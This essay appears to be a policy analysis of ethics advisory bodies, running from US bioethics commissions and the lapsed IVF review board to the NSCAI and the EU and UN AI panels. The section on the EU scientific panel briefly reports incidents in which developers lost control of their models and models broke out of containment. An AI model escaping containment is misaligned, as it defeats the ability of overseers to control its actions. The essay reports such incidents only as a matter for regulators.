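The main advantage of Stanford's review over ethics checks at scientific conferences is that it happens before the research is finished. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and conditionally accepted several others, and ICLR, another conference, screened 190 papers flagged for ethical concerns in 2023 (*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026)). Stanford applicants can still change their data or research question, although one told interviewers that the panel's advice came too late because the data had already been obtained.

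In its 2024 letter, Stanford HAI urged the National Science Foundation, a major federal funder of research, to ask all its applicants about possible harms to society. This would extend the review to many more universities, but it would still bind only researchers who need the grant. Bernstein and colleagues say they do not threaten academic freedom because researchers can always find money elsewhere. But that also lets researchers who dislike the panel's advice avoid it. A company that develops a frontier model with its own money does not need a grant, so the review would not cover it.

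## Expiry, deadlock and permanence

Stanford's panel can influence a project because the researchers need the grant. The US Ethics Advisory Board had similar power over IVF research in the late 1970s, and the rule that gave it that power blocked federal grants for this research for 13 years after the Board closed.

### How a safeguard became a ban

A 1975 regulation barred HEW from funding research on human IVF until an ethics board had advised the Secretary on its "acceptability from an ethical standpoint". In 1977, before the department had convened a board, Pierre Soupart, a reproductive biologist at Vanderbilt University, submitted the first application subject to the rule. He wanted to study fertilised human eggs in the laboratory. Scientific reviewers approved the plan, and in May 1978 the new Board agreed to consider it.

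Two months later Louise Brown was born in England, and in September the Secretary asked the Board to examine IVF research in general as well as Soupart's project. The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) describes eleven public hearings around the country and more than 2,000 letters, postcards and statements. The members concluded that it was ethically "acceptable" for the department to fund such research, by which they meant "ethically defensible but still legitimately controverted". They said the arguments against it were substantial.

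They also required that donors of eggs and sperm consent to the specific research, that no embryo stay in the laboratory beyond 14 days, and that only married couples supply embryos for transfer to the womb. The members took no position on how much money, if any, the department should spend. They returned the Vanderbilt application to NIH, which would check it against these conditions. Studies with other aims, such as finding the causes of birth defects, would still have to come to the Board one at a time.

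The favourable report therefore left the requirement for a working Board in place. No Secretary acted on the report, and Soupart died in 1981 without his grant.

By then the Board was gone too. Congress had created the President's Commission in November 1978, and according to the Office of Technology Assessment, policymakers did not see that the two bodies had different jobs. The Board reviewed individual research proposals, while the commission wrote reports on national questions and could not clear grants. Congress persuaded the department to divert the Board's money to the commission, and in 1980 the department disbanded the Board at the direction of the White House science office. The Board had not approved any applications, according to the Guttmacher Institute. The commission eventually got its money from other sources, but the department did not bring the Board back.

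Closing the Board violated the department's own regulation, which still required one. It also meant that no IVF project could meet the conditions for funding, although no official had ever announced a ban. NIH estimated that researchers held back more than 100 applications between 1980 and 1987 because they knew nobody could review them.

In 1988 an Office of Technology Assessment report on infertility drew attention to the missing Board, and the department promised to revive it. The department proposed a charter for 21 members who would serve four-year terms and meet about ten times a year. Most of the nearly 200 people who signed comments supported the proposal. Officials drafted a revised charter, but nobody signed it before President Reagan left office, and the first Bush administration did not set up a board either.

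The Board seems to have closed because of a muddle over budgets, but neglect is a weaker explanation for why it was not revived over the next 13 years. By 1988, reviving it needed little more than a signature. Both Republican administrations opposed abortion, and without the Board they did not have to defend a ban on embryo research. This may be why a problem everyone had acknowledged stayed unsolved, though the motive is an inference.

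Meanwhile, private clinics offered IVF to more and more patients. The Board had expected this and had argued that federal involvement could help answer safety questions and prevent abuse by encouraging well-designed studies. The National Academies later reported that IVF treatment was limited by a lack of basic knowledge about reproduction, which existed partly because ethical disputes had deprived the research of federal money. A rule meant to make officials think before funding experiments had therefore left patients with a less well-tested treatment.

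Congress ended the requirement on 10 June 1993 with an Act under which the regulation "shall not have any legal effect" (reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Fetal research* section). The Act also reversed the effect of having no board, which had previously blocked the research and now prevents the Secretary from refusing, on ethical grounds, to fund a project that has passed scientific review. To refuse, the Secretary must appoint a board of 14 to 20 people, which has 180 days to report. If most of its members favour the project, the Secretary must fund it unless their advice was "arbitrary and capricious".

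Applications for work on embryos began to reach NIH that summer, according to BioWorld, a biotechnology news service. But NIH was uncomfortable funding them without guidelines, so it convened the embryo panel whose main proposal President Clinton rejected in December 1994. Researchers told The Scientist, for its article *President's Action on Embryos Drawing Fire From Scientists*, that infertile couples would keep paying for research through their treatment at clinics. The Dickey amendment then prohibited most of the work by law. Repealing the old rule did little for embryo research because the political disagreement remained, but at least opponents now had to argue and vote for a ban.

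One weakness of the 1993 procedure is that the Secretary who wants to refuse a project also chooses the board. In June 2019 the health department announced that an ethics board would review new grant proposals using fetal tissue from abortions, according to the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *Regulation of Human Fetal Tissue Research in the United States*. The board met in 2020 and advised against funding 13 of 14 proposals. The Biden administration dropped the board the following year.

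A law that makes a company wait for an AI panel's report before releasing a model would need to specify who decides if the panel has no members. A government could leave the seats empty to ban new models if the law then blocks every release, or to remove the safeguard if the law then allows every release. Passing the decision to a named official after a fixed number of days avoids both problems, though that official would then have a reason to want the panel to fail.

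### The Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee

When Congress tried again in 1985, it kept control of the new body. A Biomedical Ethics Board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties in each chamber, would appoint and supervise a committee of 14 outside members. The committee would conduct the studies, beginning with human genetic engineering, fetal research, and the feeding of dying patients.

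The leaders of the two chambers took nearly a year to choose the twelve legislators, who then took almost two and a half years to complete the committee. Hostetler reported at the time, in *Split on Abortion Delays Bioethics Panel*, that the legislators had agreed on the committee's twelve experts by August 1987 but not on its two lay members. The law reserved the lay seats for people with no special expertise in research, medicine or ethics. Lay candidates had no professional record to be judged on, which probably made their views on abortion seem even more important.

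The committee met in September 1988 and again in February 1989. Its members included Kenneth Ryan, who had founded a hospital abortion service, and James Bopp, a lawyer for the anti-abortion movement. The people who chose the members had deliberately picked people who disagreed about abortion, believing they would divide along other lines on other subjects. By the second meeting, on genetics, this seemed to be happening.

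The legislators never let it go further, and accounts differ on what they were fighting over. The Office of Technology Assessment says in one chapter that the senators deadlocked on choosing a chairman and in another that the trouble was a vacancy. Wolf and colleagues, including Capron, who served on the committee, also say the cause was a vacant committee seat. The Institute of Medicine lists 13 names for the 14 seats, which fits their account.

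The National Commission had kept working after two of its members died, so a single empty seat need not have done this committee much harm. But Congress had made the committee's spending conditional on a full membership, so anyone who could block the last appointment could stop the work. Congress had also cut the committee's budget, which would have paid for 12 staff. The committee expired in September 1989 with two full-time staff and no report. Congress had given it until November 1990 to finish its study of fetal research, and this duty stayed in federal law until 1993, nearly four years after the committee expired.

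A body split equally between parties can still function. Congress had copied the ethics board's equal split from the board that oversaw the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced reports for more than two decades before Congress stopped its funding in 1995. That board could usually keep abortion out of its decisions. The ethics board had no procedure for breaking a tie, and two of its committee's first three subjects involved the politics of abortion or the end of life.

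The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a commission works better if it avoids extremely politicised subjects from the start, as New York's task force avoided abortion. This is sensible advice for a body that needs an early success, but less helpful to a legislature that wants advice because the subject is politicised. A simpler precaution is to let a committee work and spend money while some of its seats are empty.

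### Commissions that ended with a presidency

After 1989 Congress created no more general bioethics commissions, and presidents set them up by executive order instead, which is quick because it needs no vote. But under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a committee created by a president expires after two years unless renewed, so a later president can end one by not renewing it.

President Bush let the charter of President Clinton's commission, NBAC, expire in October 2001, almost nine months into his own term, and signed the order creating his own council that November. In June 2009 the Obama White House told that council's members that their work was over, a few months before the council's term was due to end. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bring Back the President's Council on Bioethics* questions the official explanation, that Obama wanted more practical advice, and suggests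 that he resented criticism of his decision to expand federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. The centre opposes such research and offers no direct evidence for its suspicion, but ten of the council's members had publicly criticised the decision that March.

President Obama's commission closed as he left office in January 2017, and President Trump did not appoint another.

| Body | Created by | What happened at the change of president |
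|---|---|---|
| President's Commission | Act of Congress | Continued for two years under Reagan, who replaced most members |
| NBAC | Clinton's order | Charter ran out under Bush |
| President's Council | Bush's order | Obama closed it early |
| Obama's commission | Obama's order | Closed, with no successor |

An Act of Congress prevented Reagan from closing the President's Commission when he took office, which gave it time to publish its report on life-sustaining treatment. But a new president may still ignore a commission that survives. NBAC still existed in August 2001, when Bush announced a stem cell policy much narrower than the one it had recommended. A president is more likely to use advice from people he chose, but the main drawback of replacing the commission under each new president is that its staff leave and nobody remains to press for its recommendations.

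### The 2022 appeal

In early 2022 Marcia McNutt and Victor Dzau, the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Medicine, wrote to Alondra Nelson, the interim head of the White House science office, asking the White House to bring back a presidential commission (Galvin, 2022, *NAS and NAM Presidents, Other Experts Urge Biden Administration to Reinstate Presidential*). The letter came with the paper that Wolf and colleagues had written as an independent working group.

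McNutt and Dzau listed "potentially biased artificial intelligence and adaptive algorithms" in health research and patient care among the subjects that needed attention. The paper explained that an algorithm trained on unrepresentative data may build racial bias into treatment, and that an algorithm may change with use after a regulator approves it. Neither document discussed AI outside medicine and public health. When OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months after the appeal, the United States had no national bioethics body to consider what doctors and patients should do with it.

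President Biden did not appoint a commission. Shortly before Trump returned to office, the National Catholic Bioethics Center asked him to create one, in a request that also mentioned AI in diagnosis and treatment. The centre quoted the 2022 paper by Wolf and colleagues with approval. But they had put health equity and climate change near the top of their agenda, while the centre wanted a body like Bush's council and dismissed Obama's commission as largely a rubber stamp. Both sides thought the country needed a commission, but each would probably have distrusted the other's.

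By late 2026 Trump had not appointed one either, and his administration had been reducing the number of advisers it already had. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, by Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes these changes, counted 49 NIH committees among those affected. It also found that the FDA's advisory committees met on 15 days in 2025, compared with 41 in 2024, which shows that a committee can exist in law and still do very little.

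When there is no national commission, hospitals, professional societies and universities still give ethical advice, and the Office of Technology Assessment saw some benefit in having many sources of it. But none of these institutions has a commission's standing with Congress or its power to obtain information from federal agencies.

### Permanent councils in France, Germany and Britain

Three European councils have avoided this cycle of closure and replacement, although they have very different legal foundations.

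| Council | Legal basis | Funding | Appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCNE (France) | Decree of 1983, confirmed by statute in 1994 | State budget, through the prime minister's services | President names the chair and five members from the main philosophical and religious traditions; ministers, parliament, senior courts and research bodies choose most of the rest |
| German Ethics Council | Ethics Council Act of 2007 | Federal budget | President of the Bundestag (the lower house of parliament) appoints 26 members, half proposed by the Bundestag and half by the government |
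| Nuffield Council on Bioethics (UK) | None; a charitable foundation set it up in 1991 | Nuffield Foundation, joined in 1994 by the Wellcome Trust and the Medical Research Council | Council and its funders, without ministers |

The CCNE has a recurring role in French lawmaking. France's first general bioethics laws, passed in 1994, required parliament to review them within five years. Since 2011, the CCNE has had to organise a public debate, known as the *états généraux*, before the government can propose a major reform in this field. If there is no reform, the council must still hold a debate at least every five years.

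In 2018 the CCNE ran a website and more than 200 local meetings on subjects including genetic testing, embryo research and access to fertility treatment. It had already advised in 2017 that doctors should be able to offer donor insemination to single women and lesbian couples. Opponents were active in the consultation, but the council kept to its advice, and parliament made the change in August 2021. The reform was not due to the council alone, since Emmanuel Macron had supported it in his presidential campaign. The council's clearer contribution was to give ministers a record of the public argument and a respected opinion to cite before they wrote the bill.

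Germany's first council depended on the head of government. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's cabinet created it in 2001, and critics in parliament suspected that he wanted support for research on embryonic stem cells. The 2007 Act replaced it with a body whose members serve four-year terms, renewable once, and cannot sit in parliament or government. Like the American law of 1985, the Act divides influence over appointments equally, but parliament and the government each fill their own half of the seats. Neither has to approve the other's candidates, so a dispute over one seat cannot hold up the others.

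The German council has had one slow success on the registration of sex at birth. In 2012 it recommended that people whose bodies are neither clearly male nor clearly female be able to register as "other". The following year parliament allowed only a blank entry. In 2017 the Constitutional Court ruled that this was not enough, and in 2018 parliament added a third category. But an individual had brought the case, and the court might well have ruled the same way without the council.

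Permanence did not help the council in the faster-moving dispute over Covid vaccination. In December 2021, 20 of its 24 voting members supported extending compulsory vaccination beyond health and care workers. Four months later the Bundestag rejected even a requirement limited to people over 60. The council had prestige and a legal foundation, but members of parliament had to answer to voters, and the variant then circulating was causing milder disease.

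The Nuffield Council has no official status, so ministers need not reply to it and cannot abolish it. It has worked through several changes of government. The Office of Technology Assessment found the British government's cooperation with a private council unusual and thought it contributed to the council's success.

One of its reports had a traceable effect on the law. English police could indefinitely keep DNA samples and profiles from people they had arrested, even if a court later acquitted them. In its 2007 report, the council recommended that police generally keep them only from people convicted of a crime. The European Court of Human Rights cited the report when it ruled against the British government in December 2008, and Parliament restricted the practice in 2012. The report strengthened a case that two people had brought years before it was published.

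Private support creates a different dependence. The Wellcome Trust and the publicly funded Medical Research Council both pay for biomedical research, including work on embryos. There is no evidence that they have dictated the council's conclusions, but opponents of embryo research have reason to ask whether they have. An AI council that relied on grants from AI companies would face the same suspicion and have far fewer possible funders.

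### Permanence and fixed terms

In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment found little support for a permanent American council on broad questions. People feared it would become "a self-perpetuating body in search of a mission". The 2018 survey of national ethics committees provides some evidence for this worry, since about a quarter of the committees had made no recommendations to their governments the year before.

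A closing date gives members a reason to finish. The National Commission produced 10 reports in about four years, and the President's Commission produced 12 in just over three, counting a guidebook for review boards and a final summary. People with demanding careers are also more willing to accept a job that ends. Long service can dull a group's thinking. A former member of the National Commission told the Office that by the end its ideas had become less fresh and its reactions more automatic.

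One argument for continuity is that every new body has to hire staff, find offices and learn to argue productively. Capron thought the later reports of the President's Commission were better because the members had already been through this, and the Office considered the National Commission's report on prisoners more sophisticated than its first, on fetal research. But the fetal research report led to regulations much sooner. Reputation is probably the stronger argument, because a council that has handled one subject well starts the next with some trust that a new panel lacks.

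The Office proposed matching each body's lifespan to its work. It wanted a standing board to review troubling research proposals, which can arrive at any time, and a fixed-term commission for broad questions such as euthanasia or genetic privacy. It thought single-topic panels were the worst choice because each had to start from nothing. The standing board would have cost an estimated $744,000 a year and the commission $1.92 million, though the first figure leaves out rent and other overheads that a host agency would pay.

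*Finding a Forum for Bioethics in U.S. Public Policy* (Hanna, Cook-Deegan and Nishimi, 2016), an article from the early 1990s that went online in 2016, recommended the same pair of bodies. This is hardly independent support, since Nishimi had directed the Office's study and Hanna had worked on it as a contractor. In 1993 Senator Mark Hatfield proposed a permanent board in the health department to review all NIH grant proposals. BioWorld reported that the biotechnology industry's association opposed the bill, and Congress did not pass it. After what had happened to IVF research, scientists had good reason to fear another compulsory review that might lapse.

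The distinction between the two kinds of work is sound, and the Ethics Advisory Board is the best example of why. The public loses some advice if a study of genetic privacy ends without a successor, but if a body that must approve each project disappears, every project stops or goes ahead unchecked. An AI body that reviews models before release therefore needs permanent funding and a way to fill vacancies, while a commission on the long-term effects of AI on work could reasonably close after three years.

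France combines a permanent council with a recurring deadline for parliament to revise the country's bioethics laws. Parliament has missed these deadlines. The revision due in 1999 passed in 2004, the one due in 2009 passed in 2011, and the one due in 2018 passed in 2021. But France has still revised its laws three times since 1994, while Britain, which has no such timetable, has made one general revision of its 1990 Act and has not found time for a second. The next French revision is due by August 2028.

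## Advisory commissions and expert panels on AI

Governments have also set up bodies that can only give advice on AI. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and the National AI Advisory Committee began advising the president in 2022. In 2026 the United Nations appointed a panel of scientists to report on AI every year. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed another panel to help enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. In October 2026 Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, proposed a new congressional commission in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*.

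| | NSCAI | National AI Advisory Committee | UN panel | EU scientific panel | Baird's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Advance AI for US national security | Advise the president on AI policy | Assess the evidence without prescribing policy | Advise the EU's AI Office and alert it to risks | Advise Congress on how to regulate AI |
| Who chooses members | Congress 12, Pentagon 2, Commerce Department 1 | Commerce secretary | UN General Assembly (40 members) | European Commission (60 members) | Not specified |
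| Staff and money | 26 staff, about $5 million a year | Commerce Department staff | UN staff | Staff from the AI Office and a research centre | Not specified |
| Access to information | Briefings from federal agencies | No special power | No power over companies | May ask the AI Office to question companies | Not specified |
| Duty to respond | Defense Department only, added after it closed | None | None | AI Office must decide on an alert within two weeks | None proposed |
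| Lifespan | 2018–21 | Three-year terms | Three-year term, to February 2029 | Two-year renewable terms | First report in six months |

### The National Security Commission on AI

NSCAI is the easiest of these bodies to judge because it is the only one that has finished its work. Congress created it in the annual defence act, which President Trump signed in August 2018. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New “Commission on AI”* (2018), the Act required a report within six months. But the members did not start work until 2019.

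Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021), an article in WIRED, pointed out that its other members included executives at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which compete for Pentagon contracts.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) said that Congress had included more than 19 of its recommendations in the defence act for 2021 (ExecutiveGov, 2021). Congress approved that act in December 2020, three months before the commission's final report. In a public discussion in 2023, the commission's chair, Eric Schmidt, said that "something like two-thirds" of the legislation his staff had drafted was now in the defence acts (FDD, *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC*, 2023). The two figures measure different things,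 and both come from people who worked on the commission. But Congress clearly did more with this advice than with the 120 recommendations of President Clinton's bioethics commission, which led to no legislation.

A friend with a doctorate on commissions had told Schmidt that they fail because people write a nice report, everyone admires it, and nothing happens. NSCAI's staff therefore wrote bills that legislators could copy, and intended them for the defence act because Congress passes one every year. The interim reports let the staff get proposals into the 2020 act instead of waiting for the 756-page final report. The President's Commission had done something similar with its model statute on death.

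The substance of the commission's recommendations probably mattered as much as how it presented them. According to *The Final Report*, NSCAI's mandate was to recommend how to "advance the development" of AI for national security. Federal agencies lent staff to NSCAI and spent long hours explaining their work to its members. Two recommendations that became law required no concessions from AI companies. One told the Pentagon to bring in AI specialists from companies through an exchange programme, and the other had the head of the Pentagon's AI centre report directly to the deputy secretary.

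Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained to WIRED that the commission had not recommended a comprehensive privacy law or any concrete rights for people harmed by AI. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute called it "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body". Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, replied that most of its 15 members came from outside the technology industry. That is a fair answer about membership, but the commission's mandate favoured more use of AI before anyone was appointed.

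NSCAI's success is therefore weak evidence of how a commission that proposed limits on AI companies would fare. A better comparison may be the President's Commission's plan to compensate injured research subjects, which research institutions opposed and the health department dropped.

EPIC also sued the commission and forced it to hold open meetings and disclose thousands of pages of records. These included members' ethics forms, but the details of their interests were blacked out, so outsiders could not tell which recommendations might benefit a member's company.

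In December 2021, after the commission had closed, Congress ordered the defense secretary to respond to the commission's recommendations every year for two years. *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, in ETO AGORA, required the secretary to give a timeline, a plan and any extra resources needed for each recommendation accepted, and reasons for each one rejected. This improves on the 1974 duty to respond, which did not require a timetable. But the responses went to the congressional defense committees, not to the public.

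Unlike the staff of most bioethics commissions, NSCAI's team kept working together. *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* (Miller, 2021) reports that the team continued in a private organisation, which Schmidt funded and announced four days after the commission expired. Bajraktari ran it, and in 2023 he was still answering requests from Congress about bills that had not passed. Relying on Schmidt's money created a possible conflict of interest, because he had also invested in a Pentagon contractor.

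The Cyberspace Solarium Commission was a similar commission on cyberattacks. Four of its members were sitting legislators, and its staff also wrote draft bills. Congress created the post of National Cyber Director on its advice, and one of the commission's members was the first to hold the job. But Representative Mike Gallagher, who had co-chaired the commission, speaking alongside Schmidt in 2023, said that the executive branch had not meaningfully carried out two other recommendations that were now law, a national exercise for a cyberattack and a plan to keep the economy running after one. The number of recommendations enacted therefore doesn't show how many were carried out.

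### The National AI Advisory Committee

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee covered a wider subject than the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and had less influence over the people it advised. Congress required the committee in a law that took effect in January 2021, but the commerce secretary did not appoint its 27 members until April 2022. They published their first report in May 2023. Neither the president nor the White House office they advised had to respond to the report.

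The first members' three-year terms ended in spring 2025. By then President Trump had returned to office and cancelled President Biden's main executive order on AI, so the committee had written much of its advice for an administration whose policy no longer applied. Bioethics commissions that depended on a president had the same problem.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU panel can start a formal procedure about a particular general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task. Members can prepare a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk" under the Act. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is that powerful. A majority of the members, 31 if all 60 seats are filled, must vote for the alert.

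After an alert, the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on these models, has two weeks to decide whether to question the company, test the model or demand changes. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026), an alert can also lead the European Commission to classify the model as a systemic risk, which obliges the company to assess dangers and report serious incidents.

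This duty to respond is faster and more specific than any bioethics commission had, but the detailed rules make it weaker than it looks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets the AI Office ask for more information, and the two weeks start only when it has a complete alert. The Office must give reasons if it refuses to request company documents for the panel, but not if it closes an alert.

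To get those documents, the member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel, then has to convince the AI Office that the request is necessary and protects trade secrets. Only that member and the contributors to the task may see what the company sends. This access is restricted, but the National Commission had no right to information from private companies at all.

The panel depends on the AI Office in other ways too. The Office and the European Commission's research centre supply its staff. Under the regulation, members are paid only for tasks the Office has requested, so they are not paid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. Unlike the National Commission, which removed the director NIH had given it, the panel cannot remove the officials who run its secretariat.

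The panel's limited power has one advantage over that of the US Ethics Advisory Board. The AI Office can investigate a model without an alert from the panel, so investigations could continue if the panel lapsed.

Panel members may not work for an AI company or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests. Companies have seats on a separate Advisory Forum, which in November elected one co-chair from a civil society group and one from an AI company (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Ethical advice comes from a third body, the European Group on Ethics, which began in 1991 as an adviser on biotechnology. The group's recommendations, published the same month, are in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The EU has thus roughly followed Joshua Lederberg's 1968 advice to give technical and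 ethical questions to different people.

Applications for the European Commission's AI Act scientific panel closed in September 2025, but the members did not take up their posts until June 2026. On 9 October they held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, according to the European Commission. They then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies to report every case in which a model had broken out of containment, and to say whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed afterwards. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes this work and mentions no alert.

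An alert would have added little in these cases, because the AI Office was already asking questions. The panel's power to issue alerts will be tested when it sees a danger that the Office has missed or would rather not pursue. Until then, the panel's expertise may be more useful than its formal power. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff, fewer than the panel has members.

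### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The 40 members come from universities, companies, governments and civil society, and serve until February 2029, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026).

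The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's first publication, came out in July, and a full report is due in 2027. The preliminary report warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in AI's capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need scientific evidence to regulate well but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear (beSpacific's *UN – Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks*).

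The panel has a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate", according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, rather than the panel, told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Separating the evidence from the advice probably helps members from rival countries to agree, but it also leaves governments with no specific recommendation to adopt or refuse. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, voted against the panel, so the panel's reports are likely to have more influence elsewhere.

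### Company boards

In March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. President Bush's bioethics council had members who disagreed just as sharply, but it lasted eight years. No law required Google to keep its council, so the company could end the embarrassment by dissolving it.

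OpenAI announced in September 2024 that a safety committee of its board could delay a model's release until the company addressed the committee's concerns. This power resembles that of an institutional review board, except that the committee's members are directors of the company whose model they would delay.

Under the Long-Term Benefit Trust that Anthropic described in 2023, trustees with no financial stake in the company would gradually gain the right to elect a majority of its directors. The trustees do not rule on individual models. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

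These powers are stronger than an adviser's, but the companies granted them and describe them in their own words. Outsiders would find it hard to learn whether OpenAI's committee had ever wanted to delay a release and been persuaded not to.

### Baird's proposal for a congressional commission

Baird argues that developers' own warnings of catastrophe should end the debate about whether government needs to act. She wants Congress to set up a bipartisan commission quickly and give it six months to make a first report. Its members would include the leaders of relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of public interest groups and companies, AI developers among them. The commission would answer four questions:

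- What should the federal government do, and what capacity does it need to build?
- What are the responsibilities of companies that develop or use AI, and how should the law enforce them?
- How should developers, agencies and allied governments share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

A first report within six months is possible if the period starts when the members take office. The National Commission reported on fetal research about that quickly, but that was a single subject, and Baird's four questions cover most of AI policy. A commission required to answer all four would probably do well on the one or two its members cared about and neglect the rest, as the National Commission did. Congress could ask that the first report cover only the government's capacity to test models, which is the most urgent of the four questions and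 the easiest to turn into a budget.

Appointing a commission's members may take longer than writing its report. The National Commission's members took office five months after Congress created it, and the President's Commission first met more than a year after its creation. NSCAI's legal deadline had passed or nearly passed by the time its members started work. Baird's example of speed is a post-9/11 task force on intelligence sharing that set out a plan in six months. But a private foundation convened it, so it did not have to wait for Congress to agree on members. The official 9/11 Commission took about 20 months.

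Even a report delivered on time would describe technology that was still changing. The Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington research institute, ran its own AI commission for eight months, during which leading companies released about 18 frontier models. At that rate, 13 or 14 more would appear while Baird's commission wrote its first report. Baird wants Congress to require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside the companies right away, without waiting for that report.

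Including developers would give the commission members who know what unreleased models can do, but it would also give companies a vote on their own regulation. The laws that created the National Commission and the HFEA kept such insiders in a minority, but Baird proposes no limit. A commission could also get the information by subpoena, without giving companies seats. A bill before the U.S. Congress, the Economy of the Future Commission Act, would create a commission on AI's economic effects with subpoena power, according to congress.wiki, an unofficial summary.

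Putting leaders of legislative committees on a commission could help if they then introduced its bills. Judging by Gallagher's commission, this works when legislators are a minority of the members. Letting each party fill its own seats might avoid a deadlock like the one on the congressional board for biomedical ethics.

The proposal is weakest on what happens after the report. A duty to respond, like those of the 1970s, would not help much if the recommendations went mainly to Congress. NSCAI's method of drafting bills for an annual law is a better model, although it has never been tested on a recommendation that the largest AI companies opposed.

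By early December nobody seemed to have introduced a bill for Baird's commission. Interest in Congress was growing after the November elections, and Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described members' plans for the session that starts in January. House Democrats already had a group called a commission on AI, but it belongs to one party. In June it rejected a draft law that a Republican and a Democrat had written (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026)).

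The proposal closest to Baird's idea was for a Senate select committee on AI, which came as Democrats debated how to regulate the technology quickly (Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026)). Only senators can sit on a select committee, so it could start sooner than a commission that has to recruit outside members. However, developers and independent experts would appear only as witnesses.

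## Proposals for an AI body that can permit or refuse

Baird's commission could only make recommendations. Several other proposals from 2026 would let an official or an industry body stop a company from releasing a frontier model. Britain requires a licence for embryo research, but neither the EU nor the United States requires one for releasing a model. Officials in both can sometimes force a company to change a model or take it off the market.

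### Who can compel developers today

The European Commission's AI Office has the clearest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, with outside experts if it wishes, and to demand access to them. If an evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can order the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. But a company does not need the Office's consent to release a model, so the Office will often be dealing with models that people already use.

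The US Commerce Department has a centre that tests AI models companies agree to show it. The department set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, after an executive order from President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May, Fortune (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it evaluate some of their models before release. By November it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale. The latest name presumably follows from Trump's order of 29 September telling agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Because the executive branch created the centre without an Act of Congress, officials could change its name and purpose without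 a vote.

Its leadership has been just as unstable. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported in July that the director, Chris Fall, had resigned after about three months. The administration had replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he had worked for Anthropic. If past work for a leading AI company disqualifies a candidate, the government will struggle to find a director with first-hand experience of frontier models.

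The centre has also lost work to other agencies. In the spring Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, compared the system the administration was planning to FDA drug approval. A leaked draft order would have given classified evaluations to the National Security Agency (NSA), according to Tech Policy Press, but the administration postponed it. Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and outlines a voluntary review. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, says the order made the NSA, the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency, which had lost a third of its staff, jointly responsible for setting up classified tests.

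The same month, the government showed that it could stop a release without any such system. Three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to order the company to suspend access for every foreign national worldwide. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) recounts that in practice Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone for a time. The company said the order, which arrived on a Friday evening, did not explain the security concern in detail.

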